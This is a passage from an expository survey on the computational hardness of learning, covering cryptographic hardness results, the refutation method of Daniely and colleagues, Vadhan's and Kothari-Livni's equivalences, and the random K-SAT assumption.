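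The difficulty is how much longer than the target the learner's output may be. Hirahara's result allows the output to be longer by a factor of n^(o(1)), which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, but an improper learner's output may be longer by any polynomial factor. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) allows much longer output, but only for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. Assuming a randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it shows that learning monotone formulas of size n takes time n^(Ω(log n)), even if the learner may output monotone circuits of more than polynomial size. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted three months after the paper was published in July 2026. However, the paper's reduction turns a formula with n variables into a learning problem of size 2^(O(√n)),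 so a polynomial-time learner would solve satisfiability in time 2^(O(√n)). This is far faster than the new algorithms, so a weaker assumption could still rule out such a learner.

### The connection with Heuristica

Later work also explains why worst-case assumptions have been so hard to use. Nanashima and Hirahara proved in 2021 that PAC learning becomes largely easy if NP problems are easy on average, although it looks like a worst-case problem because the learner must succeed for every target and every distribution. Suppose every NP problem has an efficient algorithm that may give up on a small fraction of random instances but never gives a wrong answer. Then polynomial-size circuits are learnable on every distribution that a small circuit can sample, even in the agnostic setting.

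If someone derived the hardness of learning on such distributions from the worst-case hardness of NP, then by Hirahara and Nanashima's theorem, worst-case hardness of NP would also imply average-case hardness, at least for algorithms that never give wrong answers. The proof would therefore rule out this form of Heuristica. Whether worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness is one of the main open problems in complexity theory, and it can be stated without reference to learning.

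Relativizing proofs cannot derive the average-case hardness of NP from its worst-case hardness. Impagliazzo in 2011, and Nanashima with a stronger construction, found oracles relative to which NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average. Almost all reductions in theoretical computer science relativize, including the one from learning to average-case NP problems. Hirahara's proof that learning programs is NP-hard does not relativize, and Nanashima suggests that the average-case version of that problem may offer a way to rule out Pessiland. But Cavalar and colleagues describe NP-hardness of improperly learning general circuits as "beyond reach at this point in time". Proofs that learning is hard when the learner can output any hypothesis and receives polynomially many examples therefore use stronger assumptions, most of them about random instances.

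## Hardness from pseudorandom functions and encryption

The first hardness results for learners with unrestricted output came from cryptography. An encryption scheme is useful only if someone who has seen many encrypted messages still cannot read the next one. This nearly means that the decryption rule cannot be learned from examples. As Servedio notes, Valiant made this connection in the 1984 paper that defined PAC learning. His argument relied on pseudorandom functions, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had just introduced.

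### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function family contains, for every n-bit key s, a function f_s from n-bit strings to {0, 1} that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. For a random key s, no efficient algorithm can tell f_s from a truly random function noticeably better than chance, even if it can query the function at any input. In a truly random function, a separate fair coin toss decides the value at each of the 2^n inputs.

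Suppose an efficient algorithm learns a class that contains such a family. The following procedure then tells the two kinds of function apart. It has access to an unknown function g, which is either f_s for a random s or truly random.

1. Run the learner with a permitted error of 10%. Whenever it requests an example, draw a random input x and supply (x, g(x)).
2. Compare the learner's rule h with g on 1,000 fresh random inputs.
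3. Answer "pseudorandom" if h is right on at least 750 of them, and "random" otherwise.

If g is f_s, then the target belongs to the class, and h is very likely to be right on about 900 inputs or more. If g is truly random, its values at new inputs are coin tosses independent of the examples, so h is right about half the time, and the chance that it is right on 750 or more is below e^(−125). The test inputs are almost certainly new, because when n = 100, even a million examples cover a tiny fraction of the 2^100 possible inputs. The procedure would therefore efficiently distinguish f_s from a random function, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

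The argument also works for a weak learner, although a smaller advantage over guessing takes more test inputs to detect. It works for a learner that makes membership queries, which request the labels of inputs it chooses, because the procedure can pass each query on to g. Pseudorandom functions are therefore hard to learn even with uniformly random inputs and queries, two advantages that an ordinary PAC learner lacks. For 100-bit keys, the usual counting bound shows that about 7,400 examples suffice for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of data.

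Any one-way function yields a pseudorandom function family, so polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn if one-way functions exist. To prove that smaller classes are hard to learn, cryptographers needed pseudorandom functions that are simpler to compute. Naor and Reingold found some that can be computed with five layers of majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1, so it is a threshold neuron with equal weights. Their functions are pseudorandom if no polynomial-time algorithm can factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Under that assumption, networks of depth five are hard to learn even on uniformly random inputs.

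Michael Kharitonov reached similar conclusions in 1993, under similar assumptions, using pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer random-looking one. Kharitonov also studied constant-depth circuits whose AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Linial, Mansour and Nisan had shown how to learn these circuits on uniformly random inputs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n raised to a power of log n. Kharitonov proved that no algorithm can learn them much faster, even with queries, if random Blum integers are hard to factor within some sub-exponential time bound.

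### The eavesdropper as a learner

Kearns and Valiant started from public-key encryption instead. Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret. An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt random messages with the published method and record each ciphertext with its message. Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption function, with the ciphertext as the input and the message as the label. If Eve had an efficient learner for a class containing that function, she could decrypt messages that Bob sends to Alice.

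The target in this learning problem is a simple function, because anyone with the secret key can decrypt quickly. Kearns and Valiant contrast this with the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob share a list of random bits as long as everything they will ever send. Eve cannot break the one-time pad however long she computes, but no small rule connects its ciphertexts to its messages, so her failure is no evidence that small rules are hard to learn.

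Their main example is the RSA encryption scheme. Alice picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product N and an exponent e. Bob encrypts a number x as

y = x^e mod N,

the remainder when x^e is divided by N. Alice decrypts by computing y^d mod N, where the exponent d is easy to find for anyone who knows p and q. PAC learning needs a one-bit label, so Kearns and Valiant use the last bit of x, which is 1 if x is odd. Alexi and colleagues had proved in 1988 that guessing this bit with a noticeable advantage is as hard as recovering all of x. Even a weak learner would therefore break RSA.

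For example, if p = 5 and q = 11, then N = 55, and e = 3 goes with d = 27. Bob encrypts 7 as 13, because 7³ = 343 leaves remainder 13 when divided by 55. The corresponding example has 13 in its input and the label 1, since 7 is odd.

The usual way to compute 13^27 is to square repeatedly, and each squaring needs the result of the previous one. A circuit that works this way is deep, so the argument so far shows hardness only for deep circuits. Kearns and Valiant avoided this limitation by adding the squares to the input. The learner receives the list 13, 13², 13⁴, 13⁸, 13¹⁶ and so on, all modulo 55, instead of 13 alone. The list begins 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. Eve can compute it without the secret key, so it does not help her break the scheme. The target function now only has to multiply the entries whose exponents add up to 27. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, these are 31, 36, 4 and 13, and their product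 modulo 55 is 7.

Beame, Cook and Hoover had shown that circuits of logarithmic depth can multiply such a list, and any circuit of that depth can be written as a Boolean formula of polynomial size. This approach requires a longer input. For primes of 1,024 bits, each example has about 4.2 million bits, but the input length is still polynomial in the length of the key.

The same method works with factoring Blum integers or recognizing quadratic residues in place of RSA. Quadratic residues are the numbers that leave the same remainder modulo N as some perfect square. If any of these three problems is hard, then it is also hard to learn Boolean formulas, threshold circuits of some constant depth, and finite automata, which are machines that read the input one bit at a time and have a limited number of internal states. Kearns and Valiant describe the threshold circuits as simplified neural networks.

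| Hypothesis class | Assumption | Learners that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-size circuits | One-way functions exist | Polynomial-time learners, even with uniform inputs and queries |
| Majority circuits of depth five | Factoring Blum integers is hard | Polynomial-time learners, even with uniform inputs and queries |
| Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | Random Blum integers are hard to factor even in some sub-exponential time | Learners much faster than quasi-polynomial time, even with uniform inputs and queries |
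| Boolean formulas, finite automata, threshold circuits of some constant depth | RSA, factoring Blum integers or recognizing quadratic residues is hard | Distribution-free learners in polynomial time, even weak ones |

In the encryption argument, every input from the hard distribution is a number followed by its successive squares. Almost no bit strings have this form, so the argument does not show that any of these classes is hard to learn on uniform or Gaussian inputs.

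It also does not cover membership queries, since querying a ciphertext amounts to asking Alice to decrypt it. Some encryption schemes are believed to stay secure against an attacker who can request decryptions, and Angluin and Kharitonov used them to extend several of the results to learners with queries. The result for finite automata cannot be extended this way, because Angluin had already found an efficient algorithm that learns them with queries.

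### Why the method stopped short of small networks

Both arguments need a hypothesis class that can compute some cryptographic function. For an encryption scheme, this function is decryption with the secret key built in. Kearns and Valiant point out that assuming only that some secure scheme exists would give hardness just for polynomial-size circuits, because we wouldn't know how simple decryption is. Proving hardness for a smaller class requires a specific scheme whose decryption is simple enough for that class to compute.

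Polynomial-size DNF formulas cannot compute pseudorandom functions, so this approach cannot show that they are hard to learn. If the formulas could compute one, they would be hard to learn on uniformly random inputs with queries, but Jackson gave an efficient algorithm for that problem in 1997. Uniform inputs make DNF formulas easier to learn because the learner can ignore long terms. A term with 30 variables, for example, is true on about one random input in a billion.

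The same argument rules out small networks. Gopalan, Klivans and Meka showed how to learn any function of k halfspaces on uniform inputs with queries, in time (n/ε)^(O(k)). Every threshold network with k neurons in its first hidden layer is such a function, however many layers follow. If k is constant, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the network cannot compute a pseudorandom function.

These algorithms do not rule out an approach based on encryption, because ciphertexts need not be uniformly distributed and Eve may not be able to make queries. The obstacle to that approach is that DNF formulas are too weak for number-theoretic computations. Even constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot multiply two n-bit numbers.

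Other kinds of encryption have simpler decryption. Klivans and Sherstov used lattice-based schemes to show that intersections of n^c halfspaces are hard to learn, for any constant c > 0. In 2010 Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson proposed schemes in which decryption depends on only O(log n) bits of the ciphertext. Any function of c·log₂ n bits has a truth table with n^c rows, so it can be written as a DNF formula with at most n^c terms. Polynomial-size DNF formulas are therefore hard to learn if these schemes are secure. Their security rests on new assumptions about random combinatorial problems, which had been studied far less than factoring. Neither result applies to much smaller classes, such as DNF formulas with log n terms or networks with log n hidden neurons.

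### From hard learning back to cryptography

In *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (1993), Blum, Furst and colleagues studied the reverse direction, whether a hard learning problem can be used to build cryptography. Hardness in the PAC model is not obviously enough. For example, they imagine an algorithm that learns every DNF formula with up to n² terms when n is even, and all but a few scattered ones when n is odd. This algorithm is not a PAC learner, but a cryptographer cannot use its failures without a way to generate formulas on which it fails.

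They therefore defined an average-case version of learning, in which the target as well as the inputs comes from a fixed distribution. An algorithm succeeds if it usually predicts the label of a new input, where "usually" takes in the random choice of target. Suppose that no efficient algorithm can do this accurately for some class, and that the targets and inputs are easy to generate. Then the following function is hard to invert. It uses its random input bits to choose a target f and inputs x₁, …, x_m, and outputs

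x₁, …, x_m, f(x₁), …, f(x_m).

To invert it, an algorithm must find random bits that produce the same output. Those bits specify a function f′ in the class that agrees with f on all m examples. By the counting bound, f′ is very likely to predict new labels well if m is large enough, so an algorithm that can invert it could be used to learn the class.

Conversely, if one-way functions exist, then so do pseudorandom functions, which are hard to learn on average. The average-case hardness of learning polynomial-size circuits is therefore equivalent to the existence of one-way functions.

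If even weak prediction is hard on uniform inputs, the same construction gives a pseudorandom generator. With n = 100 and targets that take 200 random bits to choose, 300 examples turn 30,200 random bits into 30,300 random-looking ones. The output looks random because any algorithm that could distinguish the true labels from coin tosses would give us a weak predictor. If we replace the labels with coin tosses one at a time, the algorithm's behaviour must change noticeably at some step, so it can distinguish a genuine label from a coin toss at that position. To predict the label of a new input, we place the input at that position and try both labels. If the algorithm accepts only one of them as genuine, we predict that one, and otherwise we guess.

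The same kind of problem also gives an encryption scheme in which two people share the target f as their secret key. To send a bit b, one of them sends a random input that f labels b. The other only has to evaluate f to read the bit, so a simple class that is hard to learn would give very simple encryption.

Blum and colleagues proposed a candidate hard-to-learn function among the DNF formulas. It uses two separate sets of log₂ n variables and outputs the XOR of the first set's parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) and the second set's majority value. For n = 1,024, the function depends on only 20 variables, but the learner does not know which ones. The fastest general method in Servedio's survey for functions of k unknown variables takes about n^(0.6k) steps, or roughly 10^36 in this case. The function is easy to learn if the learner can make queries.

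They also built a generator from parity functions with noise. A learner can find the hidden set of variables by solving linear equations when there is no noise, but no efficient method is known when, for example, 10% of the labels are flipped. The generator outputs random inputs together with their noisy parities. With n = 100 variables, its output is longer than its random seed once there are at least 189 examples, even counting the random bits used to choose which labels to flip.

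If finding the hidden set is hard, then predicting parities even slightly better than chance is hard too. To test whether a variable belongs to the set, replace its value with a fresh random bit in every example. If the variable is irrelevant, a weak predictor works as well as before. If it belongs to the set, the labels no longer have any connection with the inputs, and the predictor can only guess. Repeating the test for each variable reveals the whole set. (The predictor may work only for most hidden sets, so Blum and colleagues first combine the unknown parity with a random one.)

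Cryptographic hardness results therefore prove more than is needed to rule out efficient PAC learning. PAC learning is already hard if every efficient algorithm fails on some target and some distribution, which may differ between algorithms. A one-way function gives a single way of generating targets on which every efficient algorithm fails. The existence of auxiliary-input one-way functions is a weaker assumption, but it is enough to make PAC learning hard.

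Public-key encryption requires an even stronger form of hardness, because Eve knows N and e and so has the program that generates her examples, whereas a PAC learner sees only the examples. Liu, Mazor and Pass, in *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption*, study learning problems in which a small circuit generates the examples, restricted to cases where the circuit and its solution can be computed quickly from a description close to the shortest possible. They show that hardness for learners that can read the circuit's code is equivalent to the existence of public-key encryption, while hardness for learners that can only draw examples from the circuit is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions.

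### How well the assumptions have held up

If someone found a fast way to factor, the theorems based on factoring would still be true, but they would no longer be evidence that learning is hard. Liu and colleagues note that quantum algorithms can efficiently solve the number-theoretic problems behind public-key encryption. A quantum learner could factor the N that appears in every RSA example, work out d and label new inputs correctly, so the results based on RSA and factoring apply only to learners that run on ordinary computers.

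AI systems have recently found new attacks on deployed cryptography. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, which are considered outdated, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A saving at one key size does not contradict learning theory's assumption that no algorithm factors numbers in time polynomial in their length.

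In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", and that they pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

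The companies did not say which schemes are affected or how much faster the new attacks are, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had referred only to "some cryptographic systems currently in use" in an announcement quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), both published on 6 December, described the findings in the same general terms.

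It is therefore unknown whether the weaknesses affect any of the problems used by Kearns and Valiant, Kharitonov, or Naor and Reingold. Even if they do, the attacks would break the theorems' assumptions only if they were fast enough, which for most of the theorems means polynomial time. The hardness of learning polynomial-size circuits is less vulnerable because it follows from any secure one-way function, and the post-quantum standards would supply one if they are secure. The hardness of learning constant-depth threshold circuits does not depend on number theory alone either, since these circuits include the intersections of halfspaces that Klivans and Sherstov proved hard to learn if certain lattice problems are hard.

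## How a learning algorithm can be used to refute random formulas

Hardness proofs based on encryption need a hypothesis class that can decrypt messages, which is difficult for a small network. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) introduced a method that starts from random logical formulas instead. The method turns an efficient learner for a suitable class into an efficient algorithm for recognizing that a random formula has no solution. If no such algorithm exists, the class cannot be learned efficiently.

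### Random formulas and refutation

A constraint satisfaction problem has n variables, each true or false, and a fixed predicate P that accepts some combinations of K truth values and rejects the rest. A constraint applies P to K different variables, any of which may be negated. In 3-SAT, P is the OR of three values, so a constraint might be (x₂ OR NOT x₅ OR x₉). Other common predicates are XOR and majority. An instance, or formula, is a list of m constraints, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values to the variables satisfies all of them.

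We generate a random instance by drawing each constraint independently and uniformly from all possible constraints. With enough constraints, the instance is almost certainly unsatisfiable. A fixed assignment satisfies a random 3-SAT clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of assignments to n variables that satisfy all m clauses is 2^n·(7/8)^m. For 100 variables and 600 clauses, this is about 0.00002.

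An algorithm that called every formula unsatisfiable would be right about nearly all random ones, but its output would be uninformative. A refutation algorithm must therefore output "satisfiable" with probability at least 3/4 on every satisfiable instance, and "random" with probability at least 3/4 on all but a vanishing fraction of random instances. Because the first condition covers every satisfiable instance, repeated outputs of "random" are strong evidence that an instance has no solution. Refutation gets easier as the number of constraints grows, since an algorithm can ignore the extra ones.

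### Turning constraints into labelled examples

Daniely and colleagues reverse the usual view of a formula as a fixed function that takes assignments as input. Each assignment ψ defines a function h_ψ on constraints, with h_ψ(C) = 1 if ψ satisfies C and 0 otherwise. A formula becomes the list of examples (C₁, 1), …, (C_m, 1), and finding a satisfying assignment means finding a function h_ψ that labels every example correctly.

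Every label in this list is 1, so the constant function 1 fits it perfectly, whatever the formula. For the list to be useful, the labels must agree with a satisfying assignment if there is one, but be unpredictable if the formula is random.

*More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) used an earlier, more limited version of the method with the majority predicate, which makes a simple example. If true is 1 and false is −1, the clause MAJ(NOT x₂, x₃, x₆) can be represented by the vector (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1). An assignment satisfies the clause exactly when its inner product with this vector is positive. A coin toss then determines the label. On heads, the vector stays the same and is labeled 1. On tails, all its signs are flipped to get (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, −1), which is labeled −1. Either way, the halfspace whose weights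 are the assignment labels the example correctly exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause.

If the clause is random, however, the label is a coin toss independent of the vector. The vector (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, −1) is equally likely to have come from the clause above with tails or from MAJ(x₂, NOT x₃, NOT x₆) with heads.

For XOR constraints, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) negates one variable and flips the label in about half of the examples. This works because negating one variable always changes the value of an XOR. Negation is less reliable for OR clauses. An OR of three values and the OR of their negations are both true in six of the eight possible cases, so negating all three often leaves the label unchanged. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) therefore first combines many clauses into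 one constraint.

The functions h_ψ form an artificial class. Proving that a familiar class is hard to learn also requires an efficient encoding of constraints as ordinary inputs, so that each h_ψ becomes a member of that class. In the majority example, the vector encodes the constraint, and each h_ψ becomes a halfspace.

### Scattered samples

A random list of examples is scattered if no function chosen in advance is likely to fit it. Daniely and colleagues call a distribution over lists (p, β)-scattered if, for every function f,

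Pr[f mislabels at most a fraction β of the list] ≤ 2^(−p).

Suppose the list has m examples whose labels are independent coin tosses. The probability that f mislabels at most a quarter of them is at most 2^(−m/8), so the list is (m/8, 1/4)-scattered.

The labels don't have to be random and could alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, as long as the inputs are independent draws from a single distribution. A function's output depends only on the input, not on its place in the list, so it can't depend on which label the input received. The probability that the function mislabels at most a fifth of the list is at most 2^(−0.09m).

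Once the labels are known, some function fits them perfectly, such as a table of the entire list. But a learner that has read only a small part of the list cannot write down that table, except by extraordinary luck.

### From a learner to a refutation algorithm

Suppose that an efficient algorithm L learns a class H. The following procedure then distinguishes lists that some function in H labels perfectly from scattered lists:

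1. Run L with permitted error β. Whenever it requests an example, pick one at random from the list.
2. Test the resulting rule h on the whole list.
3. If h mislabels at most a fraction β of the list, output "satisfiable". Otherwise, output "random".

If the formula is satisfiable, some function in H labels every example correctly. The learner's examples are drawn uniformly from the list, and a distribution-free learner has to succeed on any distribution. So with high probability, h has error at most β on the list, and the procedure outputs "satisfiable".

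Suppose that the list is (M + n, β)-scattered. The rule that L outputs depends only on the examples it reads and its coin tosses. If these take up at most M bits, L has at most 2^M possible outputs. Each rule fits the list with probability at most 2^(−M−n), so the probability that any of them fits is at most 2^(−n). The procedure therefore almost always outputs "random".

Since L is efficient, M is bounded by a polynomial in n, but we don't know in advance which one. The theorem therefore requires hardness for scattered lists of every polynomial size. A class is not efficiently learnable if, for some fixed β and every power n^c, there is an (n^c, β)-scattered distribution that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the lists that the class fits.

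### A learner that reads 1,000 of 100,000 examples

Suppose a learner reads 1,000 examples from a list of 100,000 and is allowed an error of 5%. If the formula is satisfiable, the learner's rule makes at most 5,000 mistakes on the whole list, with whatever probability the learner guarantees.

If the labels are coin tosses, the learner can do no better than memorize the 1,000 labels it has read. On the other 99,000 examples, any rule is wrong half the time on average, so the expected number of mistakes is 49,500, or 49.5% of all 100,000 examples. The standard deviation is about 157, and the probability of fewer than 25,000 mistakes is below e^(−12,000), so an error threshold of 25% separates the two cases.

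The general proof needs a longer list of examples because it counts every possible rule. If each input has 100 bits, then 1,000 labelled examples take up 101,000 bits, and the bound 2^(−m/8) requires a list of more than 808,000 examples. The theorem still holds because the list is polynomial in size.

The same test works for agnostic learners. Linear programming can recognize a fully satisfiable majority formula, so the 2013 proof uses formulas in which some assignment satisfies at least 74% of the clauses. An agnostic learner whose error is within one percentage point of the best halfspace's error is wrong at most 27% of the time, far below 49.5%.

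Refuting formulas with a weaker learner requires a longer list. A learner that guarantees only 49% error might make 49,000 mistakes on our satisfiable list, which is only about three standard deviations from 49,500. With a list of a million examples, the figures are 490,000 and 499,500, which are 19 standard deviations apart. Daniely uses longer lists to rule out agnostic learners whose error is even slightly below one half.

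If the learner could read all 100,000 examples, it could memorize them and make no mistakes in either case. The method can therefore prove that a learning task is hard only for learners that read fewer examples than the length of the lists that are hard to refute. The 2013 paper illustrates this limitation with agnostic learning of halfspaces on vectors with at most three nonzero entries, each 1 or −1. A learner with unlimited time needs on the order of n/ε² examples. Daniely and colleagues proved that no efficient learner can succeed with that many if random 3-SAT formulas are hard to refute when the number of clauses is proportional to n. But there are only about n³ possible inputs, so with on the order of n³/ε² examples an efficient learner can record the most common label for each input. They also found an efficient algorithm that needs only n²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

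### Why improper learners fail too

The procedure only evaluates the learner's rule, so the rule need not belong to H. The NP-hardness proofs for proper learning do not carry over to improper learners, because a rule outside the class may fit the lists of examples used in those proofs even when no function in the class does. For example, the halfspace that counts ones fits the lists built from 3-colouring. If the labels are coin tosses, however, any rule does badly on the examples that the learner has not read, whether or not the rule is in H.

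The argument needs average-case hardness because the procedure may give wrong answers on some unsatisfiable formulas. These formulas may produce labels with a pattern that an improper learner can find, and the procedure may then classify them as satisfiable. The procedure therefore does not solve the NP-complete problem of deciding satisfiability, so it could exist even if P ≠ NP. It contradicts only the assumption that random formulas are hard to refute.

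The barrier that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found for learning also applies to deriving that assumption from P ≠ NP. Daniely and colleagues use the same idea to show that a standard reduction from an NP-hard problem to their refutation problems would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

### Vadhan's equivalence

The method shows that hardness of refutation implies hardness of learning. Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning versus Refutation*, proved that PAC learning is equivalent to a particular kind of refutation, so hardness of learning also implies hardness of that kind of refutation.

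Let p_x be the function in the class with description x, such as the network with a given list of weights. For inputs y₁, …, y_n and bits b₁, …, b_n, consider the system of equations

p_x(y₁) = b₁, …, p_x(y_n) = b_n,

where x is unknown. It has a solution exactly when some function in the class fits all n examples. Vadhan's refuter is an efficient algorithm that must work for every choice of y₁, …, y_n. It rejects the system with probability at most 1/3 if there is a solution, and with probability at least 2/3 if the right-hand sides b₁, …, b_n are coin tosses. In random K-SAT, by contrast, the constraints are random and the right-hand side is always 1.

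Vadhan's theorem states that a class is efficiently PAC learnable if and only if it has an efficient refuter of this kind. The construction of a refuter from a learner simplifies the procedure above. If the learner needs m examples, the refuter takes 10m equations and trains the learner on m of them drawn at random. It then draws one more from the same 10m, has the learner predict its right-hand side, and rejects the system if the prediction is wrong. If the system has a solution, the prediction is wrong with probability at most 1/3. If the right-hand sides are coin tosses, the learner can only guess unless it has already seen the test equation, which has probability at most 1/10, so the prediction is wrong with probability at least 40%. Repeating the test widens the gap between these two rejection probabilities.

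The other direction has to turn a refuter, which gives a single verdict on a whole system, into a learner that can label new inputs. Vadhan uses Andrew Yao's method of next-bit prediction from 1982. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, trace its use in learning to the pseudorandom generator of Blum, Furst and colleagues, where the targets were random. To predict the label of a new input y when the target is arbitrary:

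1. Pick a random position i from 1 to n and place y there. Fill the earlier positions with correctly labelled examples, and the later ones with inputs whose labels are coin tosses.
2. Guess a label c for y by tossing a coin, and run the refuter.
3. If the refuter rejects, output the opposite of c. Otherwise, output c.

Let r_i be the probability that the refuter rejects when the first i labels are correct and the rest are coin tosses. If c is correct, the refuter rejects with probability r_i. Averaged over correct and incorrect guesses, it rejects with probability r_(i−1), so for an incorrect guess the probability must be 2r_(i−1) − r_i. The prediction is right if c is correct and the refuter accepts, or if c is incorrect and the refuter rejects. The total probability is

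½(1 − r_i) + ½(2r_(i−1) − r_i) = ½ + r_(i−1) − r_i.

Since r₀ is at least 2/3 and r_n is at most 1/3, the differences r_(i−1) − r_i add up to at least 1/3. The prediction is therefore right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(3n) for a random position. With 1,000 equations, this is only about 50.03%. That is enough for boosting because the refuter works for every choice of inputs, so the weak learner works on every distribution.

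For DNF formulas, Vadhan shows that the equations can themselves be DNF formulas. For example, a table can represent the formula (y₁ AND y₃) OR y₂, with z_ij = 1 if term i contains y_j. The formula accepts the input 101 exactly when some term does not contain y₂, the only variable that is 0. This condition is (NOT z₁₂) OR (NOT z₂₂), a DNF formula in the unknown table entries. Additional variables represent negations. Learning DNF formulas is therefore equivalent to refuting systems of DNF equations with random right-hand sides.

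### Agnostic learning on a fixed distribution

Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, independently proved a similar equivalence for agnostic learning. Their refuter receives m examples, with inputs drawn from a fixed distribution D and labels of 1 or −1, and has to distinguish "structure" from "noise". In the structure case, some function c in the class has a correlation of at least δ with the labels, meaning the average of c(x)·y is at least δ. A correlation of 0.2, for example, corresponds to an error of 40%. In the noise case, the labels are uniformly random.

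With unlimited time, the refuter could search the whole class for the function that best matches the labels. This works if m is large enough that no function in the class matches pure noise well. Statisticians measure how well a class can match noise by its Rademacher complexity,

R_m = E[max over c of (1/m)·(σ₁c(x₁) + … + σ_m c(x_m))],

where the σ's are coin tosses with values 1 and −1. It is 0 for a class with a single function, and 1 for a class that can label the m inputs in every possible way. Kothari and Livni define refutation complexity as the number of examples needed when the refuter's running time is limited, and show that it determines how many examples an efficient agnostic learner needs.

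Kothari and Livni call this characterization exact, but their detailed bounds match only up to a polynomial. Their reduction turns a refuter that uses m examples into a learner that uses on the order of m³/ε² examples to get within δ + ε of the best error. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) shows that the reduction can require more examples than a direct method. When learning with an oracle that gives information about data sets but never returns a rule, the reduction takes d³/ε⁸ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, while a direct method takes d³/ε².

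Kothari and Livni's equivalence holds separately for each distribution D, whereas Vadhan's needs a refuter that works for all inputs. Kothari and Livni's is for agnostic learning, where boosting can change the labels and leave the distribution of inputs alone. Vadhan's is for realizable learning, where changed labels might not fit any function in the class, so boosting changes the distribution instead. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) extends Vadhan's version to distribution-free agnostic learning. The refuters it uses must also not reject systems in which only somewhat more than half of the equations can hold at once.

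These equivalences can also produce learning algorithms. Goldberg and colleagues explain how Hirahara and Nanashima used Kothari and Livni's result to prove that learning is largely easy if NP problems are easy on average. Suppose a circuit with a 2,000-bit description labels 100,000 inputs. Given the inputs, a short program can reproduce all the labels from those 2,000 bits, whereas labels chosen by coin toss would almost certainly take close to 100,000 bits to describe. An algorithm that estimates how far data can be compressed can therefore tell the two cases apart, which makes it a refuter, and Kothari and Livni's result turns it into a learner. If NP problems are easy on average, such an algorithm exists for inputs that a small circuit can generate.

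### How this differs from planting a cryptographic function

The refutation argument assumes only that no efficient algorithm can tell random formulas from all satisfiable ones. Different algorithms may fail on different satisfiable formulas, whereas cryptography needs a single method of generating targets that defeats every efficient algorithm. The argument also doesn't require anyone to generate a satisfiable formula together with its hidden solution, and the length of the list can depend on the learner.

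Vadhan compares the refutation problem with weak pseudorandom functions, which need to look random only on random inputs:

| What is assumed to be hard | Target function | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing a weak pseudorandom function from coin tosses | Random | Random |
| The same, with an auxiliary input | Public part worst-case, secret part random | Random |
| Refuting systems with random right-hand sides | Worst-case | Worst-case |

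The last assumption is the weakest of the three, because only an algorithm that works even on the worst possible targets and inputs would contradict it. Vadhan suggests that this may be why the new method succeeded for classes that earlier work could not handle.

Another advantage, according to Daniely and colleagues, is that constraint satisfaction problems already resemble learning problems. Reductions between average-case problems are fragile because replacing parts of an instance with more complicated gadgets usually changes the distribution of instances. A constraint with a simple predicate needs little conversion, unlike RSA decryption, which involves multiplying long numbers.

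The method still requires assuming that some specific kind of random formula is hard to refute, and such an assumption can be false. The 2014 paper relied on a very general assumption about many predicates, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer showed to be false about a year later. The reduction from refutation to learning does not depend on that assumption, and later work combined the reduction with narrower assumptions about K-SAT and XOR.

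## The random K-SAT assumption and the evidence for it

To rule out all efficient learners, the reduction from refutation to learning needs formulas that stay hard to refute at every polynomial length. No fixed clause length has this property. Random 3-SAT, for example, becomes easy to refute at about n^1.5 clauses. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz therefore made an assumption about all clause lengths together:

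For some function f that grows without bound, no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random K-SAT formulas with n variables and n^(f(K)) clauses.

Here K stays fixed while n grows. A refuter must output "unsatisfiable" on almost every random formula but never on a satisfiable one.

The function f may grow as slowly as log log K, and its values for small K do not matter. The reduction only needs, for every power n^d, some clause length K for which n^d clauses are too few. To disprove the assumption, someone would have to find a single exponent d for which n^d clauses are enough at infinitely many clause lengths.

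### Almost every long formula is unsatisfiable

The expected number of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, 2^n·(7/8)^m, falls below 1 when

m/n > ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19,

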